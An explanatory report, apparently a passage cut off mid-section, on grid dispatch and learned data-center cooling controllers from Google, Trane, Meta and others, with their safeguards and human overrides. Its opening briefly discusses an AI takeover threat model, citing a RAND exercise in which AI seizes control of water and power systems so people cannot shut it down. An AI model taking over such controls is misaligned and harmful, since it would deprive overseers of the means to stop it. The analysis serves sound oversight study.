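# AI systems in power grid dispatch and data center facility control

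## How electricity is kept in balance and who operates the controls

Power grid dispatch means telling power plants how much electricity to produce. Data center facility control means running the chillers, pumps, fans and power equipment in buildings that house large numbers of computers. Engineers automated much of both jobs decades ago. More recently they have added machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This software now forecasts demand, suggests actions to control-room staff and, in some data centers, adjusts the cooling without a person approving each change.

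These branches of engineering matter to AI safety because AI systems run on computers, which need electricity. People who control the supply can therefore stop an AI system that has gone wrong, including a misaligned one (a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), unless software has taken over the controls those people would need. RAND, an American research organization, included that exception in a hypothetical scenario for an exercise, in which AI exerts control over robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. The scenario is not evidence that any real system could do this. Whether one could depends on which controls exist, who holds them and how fast each one works.

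### Supply, demand and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants have to produce at each moment what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current runs at 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and the rate follows the speed at which the large generators spin. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each interconnected region as one large machine with every generator turning in step. If customers draw more than the plants supply, the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and frequency drops across the whole region. If the plants supply too much, the generators speed up and frequency rises. NERC compares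 the grid to a water utility, where the pumps are the power plants and the level in the storage tank is the frequency.

Frequency reveals an imbalance somewhere in the region, but not whose it is. North America has four such regions, and the two biggest, east and west of the Rockies, each contain many system operators, the organizations that keep supply and demand in balance on their own part of the grid. (NERC's name for that role is "balancing authority"; above them, reliability coordinators watch over the wider area.) So each operator in a shared region also computes its own error, in megawatts, which engineers call the area control error or ACE:

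ACE = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Power flowing out to neighbors counts as positive, and power flowing in counts as negative. B, the frequency bias, is the number of megawatts the operator must contribute to the region for each 0.1 Hz of frequency deviation. It is negative by convention. The full formula also corrects for metering errors.

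In NERC's worked example, an operator with a bias of −50 has agreed to buy 300 MW from its neighbors, its meters show 310 MW coming in, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first bracket gives −310 − (−300), or −10 MW. The frequency term gives 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, and subtracting it leaves an ACE of −5 MW. The operator's plants should produce 5 MW more, even though frequency is already a little high, because the operator is importing 10 MW more than agreed and the high frequency justifies only half of that. Software calculates ACE at least every six seconds. Texas and Quebec each have a single operator, so they can use frequency alone to balance supply and demand.

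### What acts, and how fast

The usual test of the system is the sudden loss of a power plant, which according to NERC happens somewhere every day. In the first seconds, before any controls act, rotating machines release stored energy and slow the fall in frequency. Governors, devices on individual generators that sense the local frequency, then feed in more steam, water or fuel. In one event that NERC charts in the western region, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the plant was lost. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. Central software does that over the next minutes by sending signals to other plants, while human dispatchers make further adjustments. If frequency falls too far in the meantime, relays disconnect blocks of customers that planners chose in advance, a step called load shedding that keeps the rest of the grid running.

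| Timescale | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second to seconds | Protective relays open circuit breakers at a fault; under-frequency relays shed load | Choose the settings beforehand |
| 0–12 seconds | Inertia of the rotating machines | Nothing |
| Up to about a minute | Governors on each generator | Choose the settings beforehand |
| 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control, from the control room | Supervise and adjust |
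| Minutes to hours | Dispatch and the replacement of used-up reserves | Direct it, with software doing the calculation |
| Hours to a day or more ahead | Unit commitment: which plants will be running at all | Approve schedules that software computes |

The bands overlap, and use of the terms varies a little. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) allows the minute-by-minute correction to come from "either manual or automated dispatch" and places economic dispatch, which seeks the cheapest mix of plants, in the slower band.

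Relays, governors and automatic generation control all predate machine learning on the grid, and so does the use of computers to calculate dispatch and unit commitment. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which traces human control from James Watt's steam engine onward, reserves the word "automation" for systems like these, which follow fixed rules, produce the same result every time and typically contain no AI. It contrasts them with newer autonomous systems that act faster than people can react, and treats that speed as a challenge to human control. But grid equipment acted that fast before AI, and relays have always opened breakers too quickly for a dispatcher to supervise. An article from RAND likewise credits AI with a grid that operates "by the second, much faster than human operators can respond," though governors already responded that quickly before machine learning was used on the grid.

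People did not supervise automatic grid controls as they acted, but they could predict what the controls would do. An engineer can read the setting on an under-frequency relay and know at what frequency it will trip. A learned controller has no comparable setting that an engineer can read to predict its actions, and that difference matters more than its speed.

### From the control room to the data center

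The chain of control starts with the system operator's dispatchers, who work in shifts around the clock. Their main tool is the energy management system, software that estimates the state of the grid and calculates how to respond. It gets its measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also sends commands in the other direction. SCADA typically reads instruments across the grid every two to six seconds, according to NERC. The command to a power plant is either a pulse meaning "raise" or "lower" or a target in megawatts. The plant's own control system then moves the valves, and the plant's staff can take the unit off automatic control.

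System operators routinely dispatch power plants, but only some of them also control demand. To cut off a customer, the system operator usually has to instruct the utility that owns the wires. A person in the utility's control room picks a circuit and sends a command over the utility's own SCADA to a substation, the fenced yard where transformers change the voltage. A small computer there passes the command to a circuit breaker, the switch that interrupts the current. A technician at the substation can also open the breaker by hand, and a protective relay can open it without any command.

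A line runs from the substation to the data center. On the data center's site, its own staff operate the switches, and batteries and generators can keep the computers running if the outside supply fails. A separate controller, the building management system, controls the cooling.

During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, record cold drove demand to 69 gigawatts, above the earlier figure of 67 for an extreme winter peak, according to Kroposki (2025) in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Many plants also failed in the cold. ERCOT, the Texas system operator, ordered load shedding, but the utilities chose the circuits and opened the breakers.

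"Taking over the controls" could mean at least four things: taking over the energy management system, the utility's SCADA, the plants' controllers or the equipment inside the data center. Different organizations operate them, and a program that controlled one would not necessarily control the others.

### Four levels of authority

"AI runs the grid" can describe anything from a demand forecast to a device that blacks out a suburb. It helps to ask of each piece of software how much it can do before a person has to agree. Four levels cover the cases:

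1. The software predicts. A weather app gives the chance of rain and leaves the umbrella to its owner. On the grid, a forecast of tomorrow's demand has this role.
2. The software recommends. A navigation app proposes a left turn, and the driver turns or doesn't. Engineers call this advisory mode.
3. The software acts within limits people have set, and a person can override it. Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver touches the brake. Automatic generation control works this way, as does any controller in autonomous mode with a working override.
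4. The software or device acts, and nobody can override it in time. An airbag has inflated before the driver knows of the crash. Under-frequency relays belong here.

The closest published scheme is in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which sorts oversight of critical infrastructure into four modes. Three match levels above: human approval before each action, human supervision with a right to interrupt, and full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for jobs such as millisecond load balancing, where people are too slow, as long as designers have built in safeguards. In the remaining mode, "human-in-command," people set goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them. That is not a separate level here because people on the grid do it at every level, down to the trip setting of a relay. Prediction has its own level because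 some machine learning on grids only makes predictions.

Sharma and Pursiainen rightly draw their sharpest distinction between approval, where the software acts only if an operator agrees, and override, where it acts unless an operator intervenes. If the operator is distracted, software that needs approval does nothing, while software subject only to override carries on.

That blurs the line between systems operators can override and those they can't, because an override only works if someone is ready to use it. Kroposki, who directs the power systems center at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, points out that even ordinary weather can fill a control room with alarms, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a steady stream of AI-generated alerts may overload operators and delay their response. For an operator working through two hundred alarms, a controller with a working override button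 is little different from one without. The level of automation may also vary, as Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes or run several at once for different functions.

In *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), a feature from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, power-system modeler Yousu Chen describes operators' demand for tools that show the current state of the grid, predict what comes next and then recommend an action. Such tools reach the second level of the scale. The reasons for moving to the third, where software acts by itself, are lower costs and larger reserves. In a RAND model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, software that automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved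 almost nothing in the same study.

Keeping an AI program at a modest level on the scale doesn't address every concern, because the scale describes one program in one organization and a grid region may contain dozens of both. In a separate working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while giving AI to more and more of its operators. Past a certain share, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand what their neighbors were doing. Real grids have coordination rules that the simulation may not capture, but the results suggest that a mix of operators with and without AI can cause problems even when each tool works as its owner intended.

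### Three kinds of software that go by the name of AI

Numerical optimization is the oldest of these methods in the control room. An engineer sets a goal, such as the lowest total cost, and constraints, such as meeting demand without overloading any line. An algorithm then searches for the best plan within those constraints. The algorithm does not learn from data. If the plan looks odd, staff can check it against the constraints.

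Trained predictive models and controllers learn from examples or by trial and error. A forecasting model fits past weather to past demand, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning has tried actions and kept those that scored well. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers both forecasts and real-time recommendations to operators, so the uses it describes fall within the first two levels of authority. Trained models remain weak in situations unlike their training data, and Sharma and Pursiainen argue that cascading failures are such situations. Operators also can't rely on a model's own confidence score alone. PNNL researchers trained an algorithm on data from the eastern grid, and it gave a confidence score of 85 percent. When human experts rated the same material, their scores predicted model behavior that the model's own scores had missed.

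Energy systems have used AI "for decades," according to Kroposki, and language models are among the new techniques. A large language model produces text in reply to text, and an agent is such a model connected to tools that let it query a database, run a program or send a command. Because a general language-model agent is not built for a single task, what it can do to a grid depends mostly on which tools and passwords people give it.

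The kind of software is a poor guide to how much authority it has. An electromechanical relay contains no AI but ranks at the top of the scale, while a chatbot that answers questions about operating manuals ranks near the bottom, regardless of what else its model could do.

The label "AI" in the literature does not always make clear how a tool works. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission system operator's control room, but the method it names is optimization. The tool searches for a varied set of good options and presents evidence for and against each, and a person then chooses. The same paper, co-written by staff of the European grid operators TenneT and RTE, reports that engineers dealing with an overloaded line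 have limited access to automated decision support of any kind and mostly explore remedies by hand, running simulations and drawing on experience.

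## Google's autonomous cooling controller

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which the data center must continuously move outdoors. Hot air from the servers passes over pipes of cold water, a second water loop carries the heat to cooling towers, and the towers release it outside. When the weather is too warm for the towers alone, chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, provide the remaining cooling. In a conventional plant, the building management system adjusts the chillers, towers and pumps according to written rules.

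Those rules work, but they use very little of what the equipment could do. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped design and run Google's plants, gives the toy example of ten pumps with ten possible speeds each, which can run in ten billion combinations. A real plant has many more machines. Google turned to machine learning to search those combinations. By 2018 its software was running the cooling at several data centers with the third level of authority, acting by itself but subject to override.

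### From recommendations to control

*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) described Google's first step, a neural network that predicted a facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE) with an average error of 0.4 percent. PUE is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overhead use 10 watts for every 100 that reach the computers. Joe Kava, who led Google's data centers, had no plans to let the network control anything. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," he said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

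By 2016, the engineers were reviewing recommendations from software, and people made the changes by hand. Evans and Gao (2016) explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that thousands of sensors had already recorded years of temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a group of neural networks on those records to predict the average PUE for a given choice of settings. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could discard any choice likely to break an operating limit. Gao remembers sitting with the operators at a site in an Iowa cornfield and thinking the software's recommendations had to be wrong. Gao and the operators tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell.

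The operators asked for the next step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff had learned some better habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Gao said in the interview that the operators were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the AI's recommendations. Kava and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind decided to let the software control the plant directly.

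The software needed little change to go from advising operators to controlling the cooling directly, since the difference was where its output went. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, covers both arrangements. The program scores combinations of settings and picks one. It then sends the result either to a user, who updates the settings, or to the control system, which adopts them "without user interaction."

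Connecting a program in the cloud to physical machinery was new to the team. Gao recalls standing next to a bus-sized chiller in a 90-megawatt data center when a colleague started it by changing code on a laptop. Anyone able to change that code could therefore, in principle, also operate the machinery, which makes the checks at the site more important.

### What the savings figures measure

The figure most people remember, a 40 percent cut in the energy used for cooling, comes from the 2016 recommender. Evans and Gao reported it from a live data center, where PUE fell when they switched the recommendations on and rose when they switched them off. (Gao now puts the pilot at "a couple of data centers.") The same result was a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other things cooling software can't reduce. The two percentages imply that cooling made up about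 three-eighths of the overhead at that site.

Gamble and Gao measured the autonomous controller's performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling. A ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. The controller was 12 percent better than the plants' historical performance when it launched and around 30 percent better nine months later. With a 30 percent improvement, a hypothetical plant that once needed 0.50 kilowatts per ton would need 0.35.

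The drop from 40 to 30 does not show how much of the savings was lost by removing people, because the sites, units and baselines differ. But Gamble and Gao say they deliberately gave up some savings by confining the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and that they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Google credits the rise in energy savings from 12 to 30 percent to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible but hard to confirm from what Google published. Its graph plots a trailing twelve-month average for a controller that had been running for less than a year, and Google doesn't explain what data it used for the earlier months. The period also included a winter, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water.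 No comparison plant ran under the old rules at the same time.

The potential energy savings are also smaller than a 40 percent headline suggests. Google gives its fleet-wide PUE for 2025 as 1.09. At a building with that PUE, a 15 percent cut in overhead would save a little over 1 percent of the site's total electricity. This is the benefit to weigh against the risk of giving software control of the plant, though it is still a lot of money for a company with electricity bills in the billions.

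### Eight safety mechanisms

Every five minutes, the controller takes readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It picks the combination that should use the least energy while staying within the safety limits, and sends the instructions from the cloud to the data center. The local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

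Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that keep this cycle safe. They describe most in a sentence or less, so the last column of the table below is partly inference.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the model has low confidence | The learned model |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again on site | In the cloud, the learned model's predictions and limits that operators wrote; on site, local controls |
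| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits | Sensors and ordinary software |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a breach | Local controls |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Local controls |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | The network link, with local controls at one end |
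| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant whenever the AI does not | Local controls |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any AI action | A person, and local controls that obey |

If the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, uncertainty estimation would not catch the error, and neither would the cloud check where it relies on the model's own temperature forecast. The local system doesn't use the model, so it would still reject an instruction outside its limits. An instruction within those limits could pass and let the water grow too warm later, at which point monitoring should detect the problem and return the plant to the old rules. Most of the protection therefore comes from conventional equipment that doesn't depend on the model.

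Several of the mechanisms are vulnerable to sensor errors. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, the monitoring and both layers of verification may all use the same wrong temperature.

Human override is the only safeguard listed that depends on a person acting in the moment. The five minutes between actions give an operator who notices a strange setting time to intervene, provided they know how to run the plant afterward, a skill that may fade with disuse. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators have used the override or how often the automatic failover has activated, so the public record shows how the safeguards should work but not how they have performed.

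### How the algorithm chooses

Google has not published the 2018 controller's algorithm in full. The closest published account is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a joint paper by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. It describes BCOOLER, a controller that ran the chiller plants of two commercial facilities. According to the paper, BCOOLER's core algorithm is "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers." But BCOOLER managed more equipment, including several chillers, and cooling demand changed as people came and went, so its exact numbers can't be assumed to apply to Google's system.

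Every five minutes BCOOLER goes through these steps:

1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The engineers picked these 50 from 176 that were available.
2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. Each candidate is a list of 12 settings, including the temperature each chiller should aim for, the water flow and the number of pumps and towers to run. Most candidates lie close to the current settings, with a few further away.
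3. Ten neural networks evaluate each candidate. Each network predicts average energy use over the next 15 minutes and, for each of 24 limits on the plant's measurements, how high or low the measurement will go.
4. It discards candidates that are likely to break a limit.
5. It chooses one of the rest and sends it to the building management system, which can change the action before passing it to the equipment.

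The ten networks have the same structure and learn from the same data, but they start from different random values and see the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. BCOOLER uses the standard deviation of these predictions to measure its uncertainty. It retrains all ten networks every day on all the data it has collected.

Uncertainty enters the calculation in three places, with a weight that the engineers set to 1:

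- A candidate survives if its predicted measurement + 1 × uncertainty stays at or below the limit. (For a lower limit, the sign is reversed.)
- In normal use, the winner is the survivor with the lowest predicted energy + 1 × uncertainty.
- In 5 percent of steps, BCOOLER explores. It then draws a survivor at random, with better odds for those that have a low value of predicted energy − 1 × uncertainty.

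The following example is invented. The water must not rise above 45°F, and three candidates are on the table.

| Candidate | Energy (kW) | Peak temperature (°F) | Temperature + uncertainty | Energy + uncertainty | Energy − uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | – | – |
| B | 420 ± 5 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 425 | 415 |
| C | 415 ± 20 | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 44.4 | 435 | 395 |

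BCOOLER rejects A, which would use the least energy, because adding 0.5 to its predicted temperature of 44.8 gives 45.3, which is over the limit. B and C both pass. In normal use, BCOOLER picks B, which scores 425 against C's 435. C's predicted energy is 5 kW lower, but its score is worse because the networks' predictions for C differ. When BCOOLER explores, that difference counts in C's favor, since C might use only 395 kW and trying it would show whether it does. If the scores are in kilowatts, the paper's formula and settings give C a 55 percent chance of being chosen and B 45 percent.

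At one step every five minutes, exploring on 5 percent of steps means about 14 experiments a day on a working plant. BCOOLER filters the candidates before it explores, so it never tries one like A. But the filter depends on accurate predictions, and one standard deviation is a thin margin if all ten networks have learned the same mistake from the same data. Luo and colleagues write that the method respects the limits on measurements if the prediction model is correct.

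BCOOLER could change only the 12 settings on its list. The paper prints the whole list for one site, and every entry is a temperature, a flow, a pressure or a number of machines to run. None of them controls the building's electricity supply. A controller limited to these settings could waste energy or let a building get hot, which might damage the servers in a data center, but it couldn't stop anyone from opening a circuit breaker.

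### Two trials against a tuned rival

BCOOLER ran at a university, where one chiller plant cooled several buildings, and at a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rules Trane had written, so that both ran in similar weather. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

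BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran at the same plant in the same season. The rule-based controller was also better than most, since the engineers had tuned its rules while preparing the buildings for the trial. However, the people reporting the results had built BCOOLER, and the trials covered only two sites, both in spring or autumn weather. At the site for which the paper gives a breakdown, savings were largest when the weather was cool and demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines ran near full capacity, which left few choices for the controller.

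The savings grew over time there too. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: a better model, software fixes made during that time, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They could not tell how much each contributed, and the same factors could also explain why Google's savings rose from 12 to 30 percent.

BCOOLER learned to run the cooling towers harder than the rules did, which used more power at the towers but saved more at the chillers. It also learned a less intuitive strategy, which was to compensate for a difference between two thermometers. At one point the water supply had a limit of 45°F, and the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one on the main supply pipe. Setting the chiller to 45°F would bring the main pipe to 43°F, so BCOOLER set it to 47°F to bring the main pipe to 45°F. The setting was correct, but an engineer who saw it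 would reasonably take it for a fault. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the 2-degree offset would have been wrong until the model adjusted.

The system was designed to make BCOOLER easier to turn off than on. The old rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also turn it off if they disliked what it was doing. After a manual shutdown, only a person at Trane could turn it on again.

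### Writing down the limits

Defining the limits needed to run the controller safely was one of the harder parts of the project. BCOOLER had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the measurements that followed. Software can guarantee a constraint on an action, such as "this chiller's setpoint may not exceed 42°F," by never proposing a higher value. A measurement such as water temperature also depends on the weather and the building, so the engineers could not guarantee that it would stay within its limit and tolerated small violations.

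The facility managers knew their plants well enough to judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form. Some of the limits were complicated. For example, the managers could express the maximum for one water temperature only as nested minimums and maximums over half a dozen other quantities, some of which changed with time. There were also ordinary mix-ups, such as sensors that reported in different units from those in the constraints.

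Several times the constraints contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with an empty list of candidate actions, so control returned to Trane's rules while people worked out which limits conflicted. In other cases, the engineers noticed that Trane's rules were doing things BCOOLER was not allowed to do. Both controllers also violated some limits that the managers had set too tight. These mistakes all erred toward caution and wasted only energy or time. A missing constraint would be worse, because nothing would stop the controller from taking actions it should have ruled out, and no empty list would alert anyone.

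The engineers wrote rules for choosing how many chillers to run and left the remaining settings to the neural networks. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so this choice requires looking further ahead than the 15 minutes the networks cover.

### What a well-run plant doesn't teach

BCOOLER's developers first trained models on months of records from each plant under the old control rules. These models predicted energy use accurately, but their predictions did not depend on the control settings. The old rules nearly always chose the same settings in the same conditions, so the weather and the load were enough to predict energy use, and the models never learned the effect of choosing different settings, which a controller needs to predict. The developers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved the way an engineer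 would expect. Part of the fix was to discard the old records and train only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much of the old data.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), by a separate group at Google, addresses the same problem on the server floor, where dozens of air handling units blow cooled air toward the racks. Each unit has a fan and a water valve. In the existing system, each unit had its own simple controller, which engineers had tuned by hand. Each controller operated independently of the others, so some units could sit nearly idle while others ran at full capacity.

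The new controller used a linear model instead of a neural network, and chose its actions by model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds it predicted temperature and air pressure across the floor, planned fan and valve settings several steps ahead, and carried out only the first step before planning again. To learn how the floor responded, the software spent three hours making small random changes to every fan and valve, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. These limits applied only to the fan and valve settings, not to the temperature.

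Lazic and colleagues compared three versions of the model, running each for about a day. The first had learned from the three hours of random movement, the second from a week of ordinary records (56 times as much data), and the third from three hours of operation without deliberate exploration. When the floor was close to its targets, the average cost of fan power and water was 110 for the first model, 118 for the second and 140 for the third, on the paper's own scale. The first model had the lowest cost in every band of water temperature and server load. Averaged over all hours, the first two models cost almost the same, at 115.9 and 116.6, but the second strayed from its targets more often.

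The new approach could save about 9 percent of the cost of cooling the server floor compared with the old hand-tuned controllers. This estimate is based on about a day of data from the new system and a week from the old one. The old controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were not busy. A precise figure would need longer experiments, according to the paper.

Both teams found that ordinary operating records were poor training data because a well-run plant rarely does anything unusual. A learned controller therefore has to experiment on the real equipment unless someone can build a good enough simulator, which Luo and colleagues did not have. Both teams set limits first and kept their experiments within them. Even so, an operator who agrees to install such a system accepts some trial and error on a plant that people depend on.

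### Reinforcement learning or not, and where it runs

Accounts of Google's plant controller often call it reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts the two Trane trials but won't count Google's data center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. His doubt is reasonable for the original announcements, because neither Evans and Gao nor Gamble and Gao use the term "reinforcement learning", and a system that predicts the effect of each action and picks the best could be predictive control that uses a neural network.

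The evidence that the controller used reinforcement learning comes from people who built it. Gao calls it reinforcement learning, although he has since co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells reinforcement learning controllers. Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, refer to a "core RL algorithm" similar to Google's, and Rawat knew their paper when he reached his verdict. A later patent, *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities* (Kieper, Reishus and colleagues, 2023), mentions reinforcement learning only as an example of how to train such a model. On balance, the label probably fits, since the controller kept learning from the plant it was operating.

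For safety, the label matters less than whether the controller deliberately tries actions with uncertain results. DeepMind's 2017 patent application allows this. It describes two ways of ranking settings, one that penalizes disagreement among the models and one that rewards it. Gamble and Gao mention only that the system discards low-confidence actions. Google has not disclosed whether its data centers run anything like BCOOLER's 14 experiments a day.

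It is also unclear how widely Google uses the controller. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that it was saving energy in "multiple Google data centres." Four years later, Luo and colleagues still described the algorithm as the one used to cool Google's data centers, but didn't say how many. No later count seems to be public, so the evidence supports routine use at more than one site in 2018 but doesn't show whether the software now runs most of Google's cooling or only a few plants.

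## Later learned control of data center cooling

Google's engineers let their controllers experiment on working equipment because the models had learned too little from ordinary operating records. Later projects have sought safer ways to train. Meta trains in a simulator, and a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a controller entirely on old records. Phaidra, which Jim Gao co-founded after leading DeepMind's energy team, starts training in a simulator and finishes on the live plant.

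### Training in a simulator

Many of Meta's data centers draw in outside air, mist it with water when the weather is hot or dry, and push it through the server rooms with a wall of fans. The building management system has separate control loops for temperature, humidity and airflow, and keeps the air between 18 and 30°C. Meta's learned controller sets only the airflow, which determines how hard the fans work and how much air the building has to condition.

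Meta's engineers built a physics simulator of the building, including its dimensions, materials and cooling equipment, because learning by trial and error in a live building could overheat the servers. Training starts from conditions that sensors recorded in the real building. The software tries different airflows in the simulator, which predicts the resulting temperature, air pressure and energy use. It then uses the best choices to train a policy, a function that gives an airflow for any set of conditions. The simulator can also model weather that a building has never had, and new buildings that have no records.

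In 2021, Meta began a pilot in one region in which the policy set the airflow directly. Over the next couple of years, the supply fans used 20 percent less energy on average, and water use fell by 4 percent. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their limits. The 20 percent saving applies only to the supply fans. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so moving 7 percent less air is enough to save about 20 percent of their energy.

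In August 2026, Meta said it had scaled the approach to the air-cooled data centers in its fleet. The approach is therefore in routine use, although Meta did not say how many buildings use it and still quoted the savings from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, and the company does not claim that learned controllers run those.

### Training on old records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policies trained in simulated server rooms are of little practical use because the simulations differ too much from real rooms. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but it had an easier task. Meta's policy chooses an airflow, while a policy for a server room with 11 cooling units has to choose 22 settings, a fan speed and a water valve for each unit, and deal with hot spots that move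 as the servers' work changes. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found that 18 of 28 studies of data center control had tested their methods only in simulation, and 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. They classified the studies by their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

Zhan and colleagues worked in two rooms of a large commercial data center in China that hosts a video-sharing website, with 20 months of records from one room and 15 from the other. BCOOLER's developers had discarded records like these because the old rules rarely varied their settings. Zhan and colleagues used theirs but restricted what the software could learn from them. They built the room's layout into the model by linking each sensor to nearby cooling units and other nearby sensors. They also required the model's predictions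 to be consistent when run backward in time, as basic physical laws are, which makes it harder for the model to fit coincidences in the data. Finally, they penalized the policy during training for choosing settings far from those in the records. This penalty reduces the risk of unexpected and dangerous results, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the old controller.

Training penalizes high temperatures too. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, the algorithm subtracts from the policy's score a multiple of

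ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

This term is about 0.05 at 3°C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 3.05 at 3°C above it. The policy learns to avoid heat because heat lowers its reward, whereas BCOOLER checked every candidate action against its limits before choosing one.

Every five minutes, a computer in the data center sent new fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units. It averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden jumps. The data center's operator at first allowed the software to control only 4 units in each room, then 6, then all of them. Across more than 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, the researchers observed no breach of the 25°C limit in the cold aisles. In one of these tests, the software controlled four units for 14 days. The old controllers then ran for the next 14 days and also stayed under the limit. The result is encouraging, but 2,000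 hours is only about twelve weeks, too little to show how the policy performs during rare faults.

The reported energy savings of 14 to 21 percent cover the cooling units in the room but not the chillers that supply their cold water. In one room, the units' electricity use fell from about 4.4 percent of the servers' use to 3.4 percent at best, which saved the equivalent of 1 percent of the servers' electricity. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues compared the water temperature and pump speed before and after the policy took control and found little change.

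The highest savings came from runs that controlled every unit, which lasted one day in one room and a little over two days in the other. Those runs took place in autumn, but the comparison data came from two days in May. The tests with four units took place in the same week as the comparison, so their savings of 14 to 18 percent are the better estimate. Global Data Solutions supported the experiments, helped fund the research, and employed four of the paper's authors.

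The researchers compared their method with others in a test room because overheating is unacceptable in a commercial data center. The room had 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm, a failure that measuring energy use alone would have missed.

### Why liquid cooling leaves less time

Meta's controller and the Chinese trial both cool servers with air. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* observes that researchers often test learned controllers on air-cooled sites, but AI hardware is moving to liquid cooling. NVIDIA says racks that once drew 20 kilowatts can now exceed 135, and its *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the Rubin generation as fully liquid-cooled, with no fans.

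In the usual arrangement, pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit then transfers the heat to the building's own water system, as Schulz and Ye (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives an equation for how quickly a rack warms. In words:

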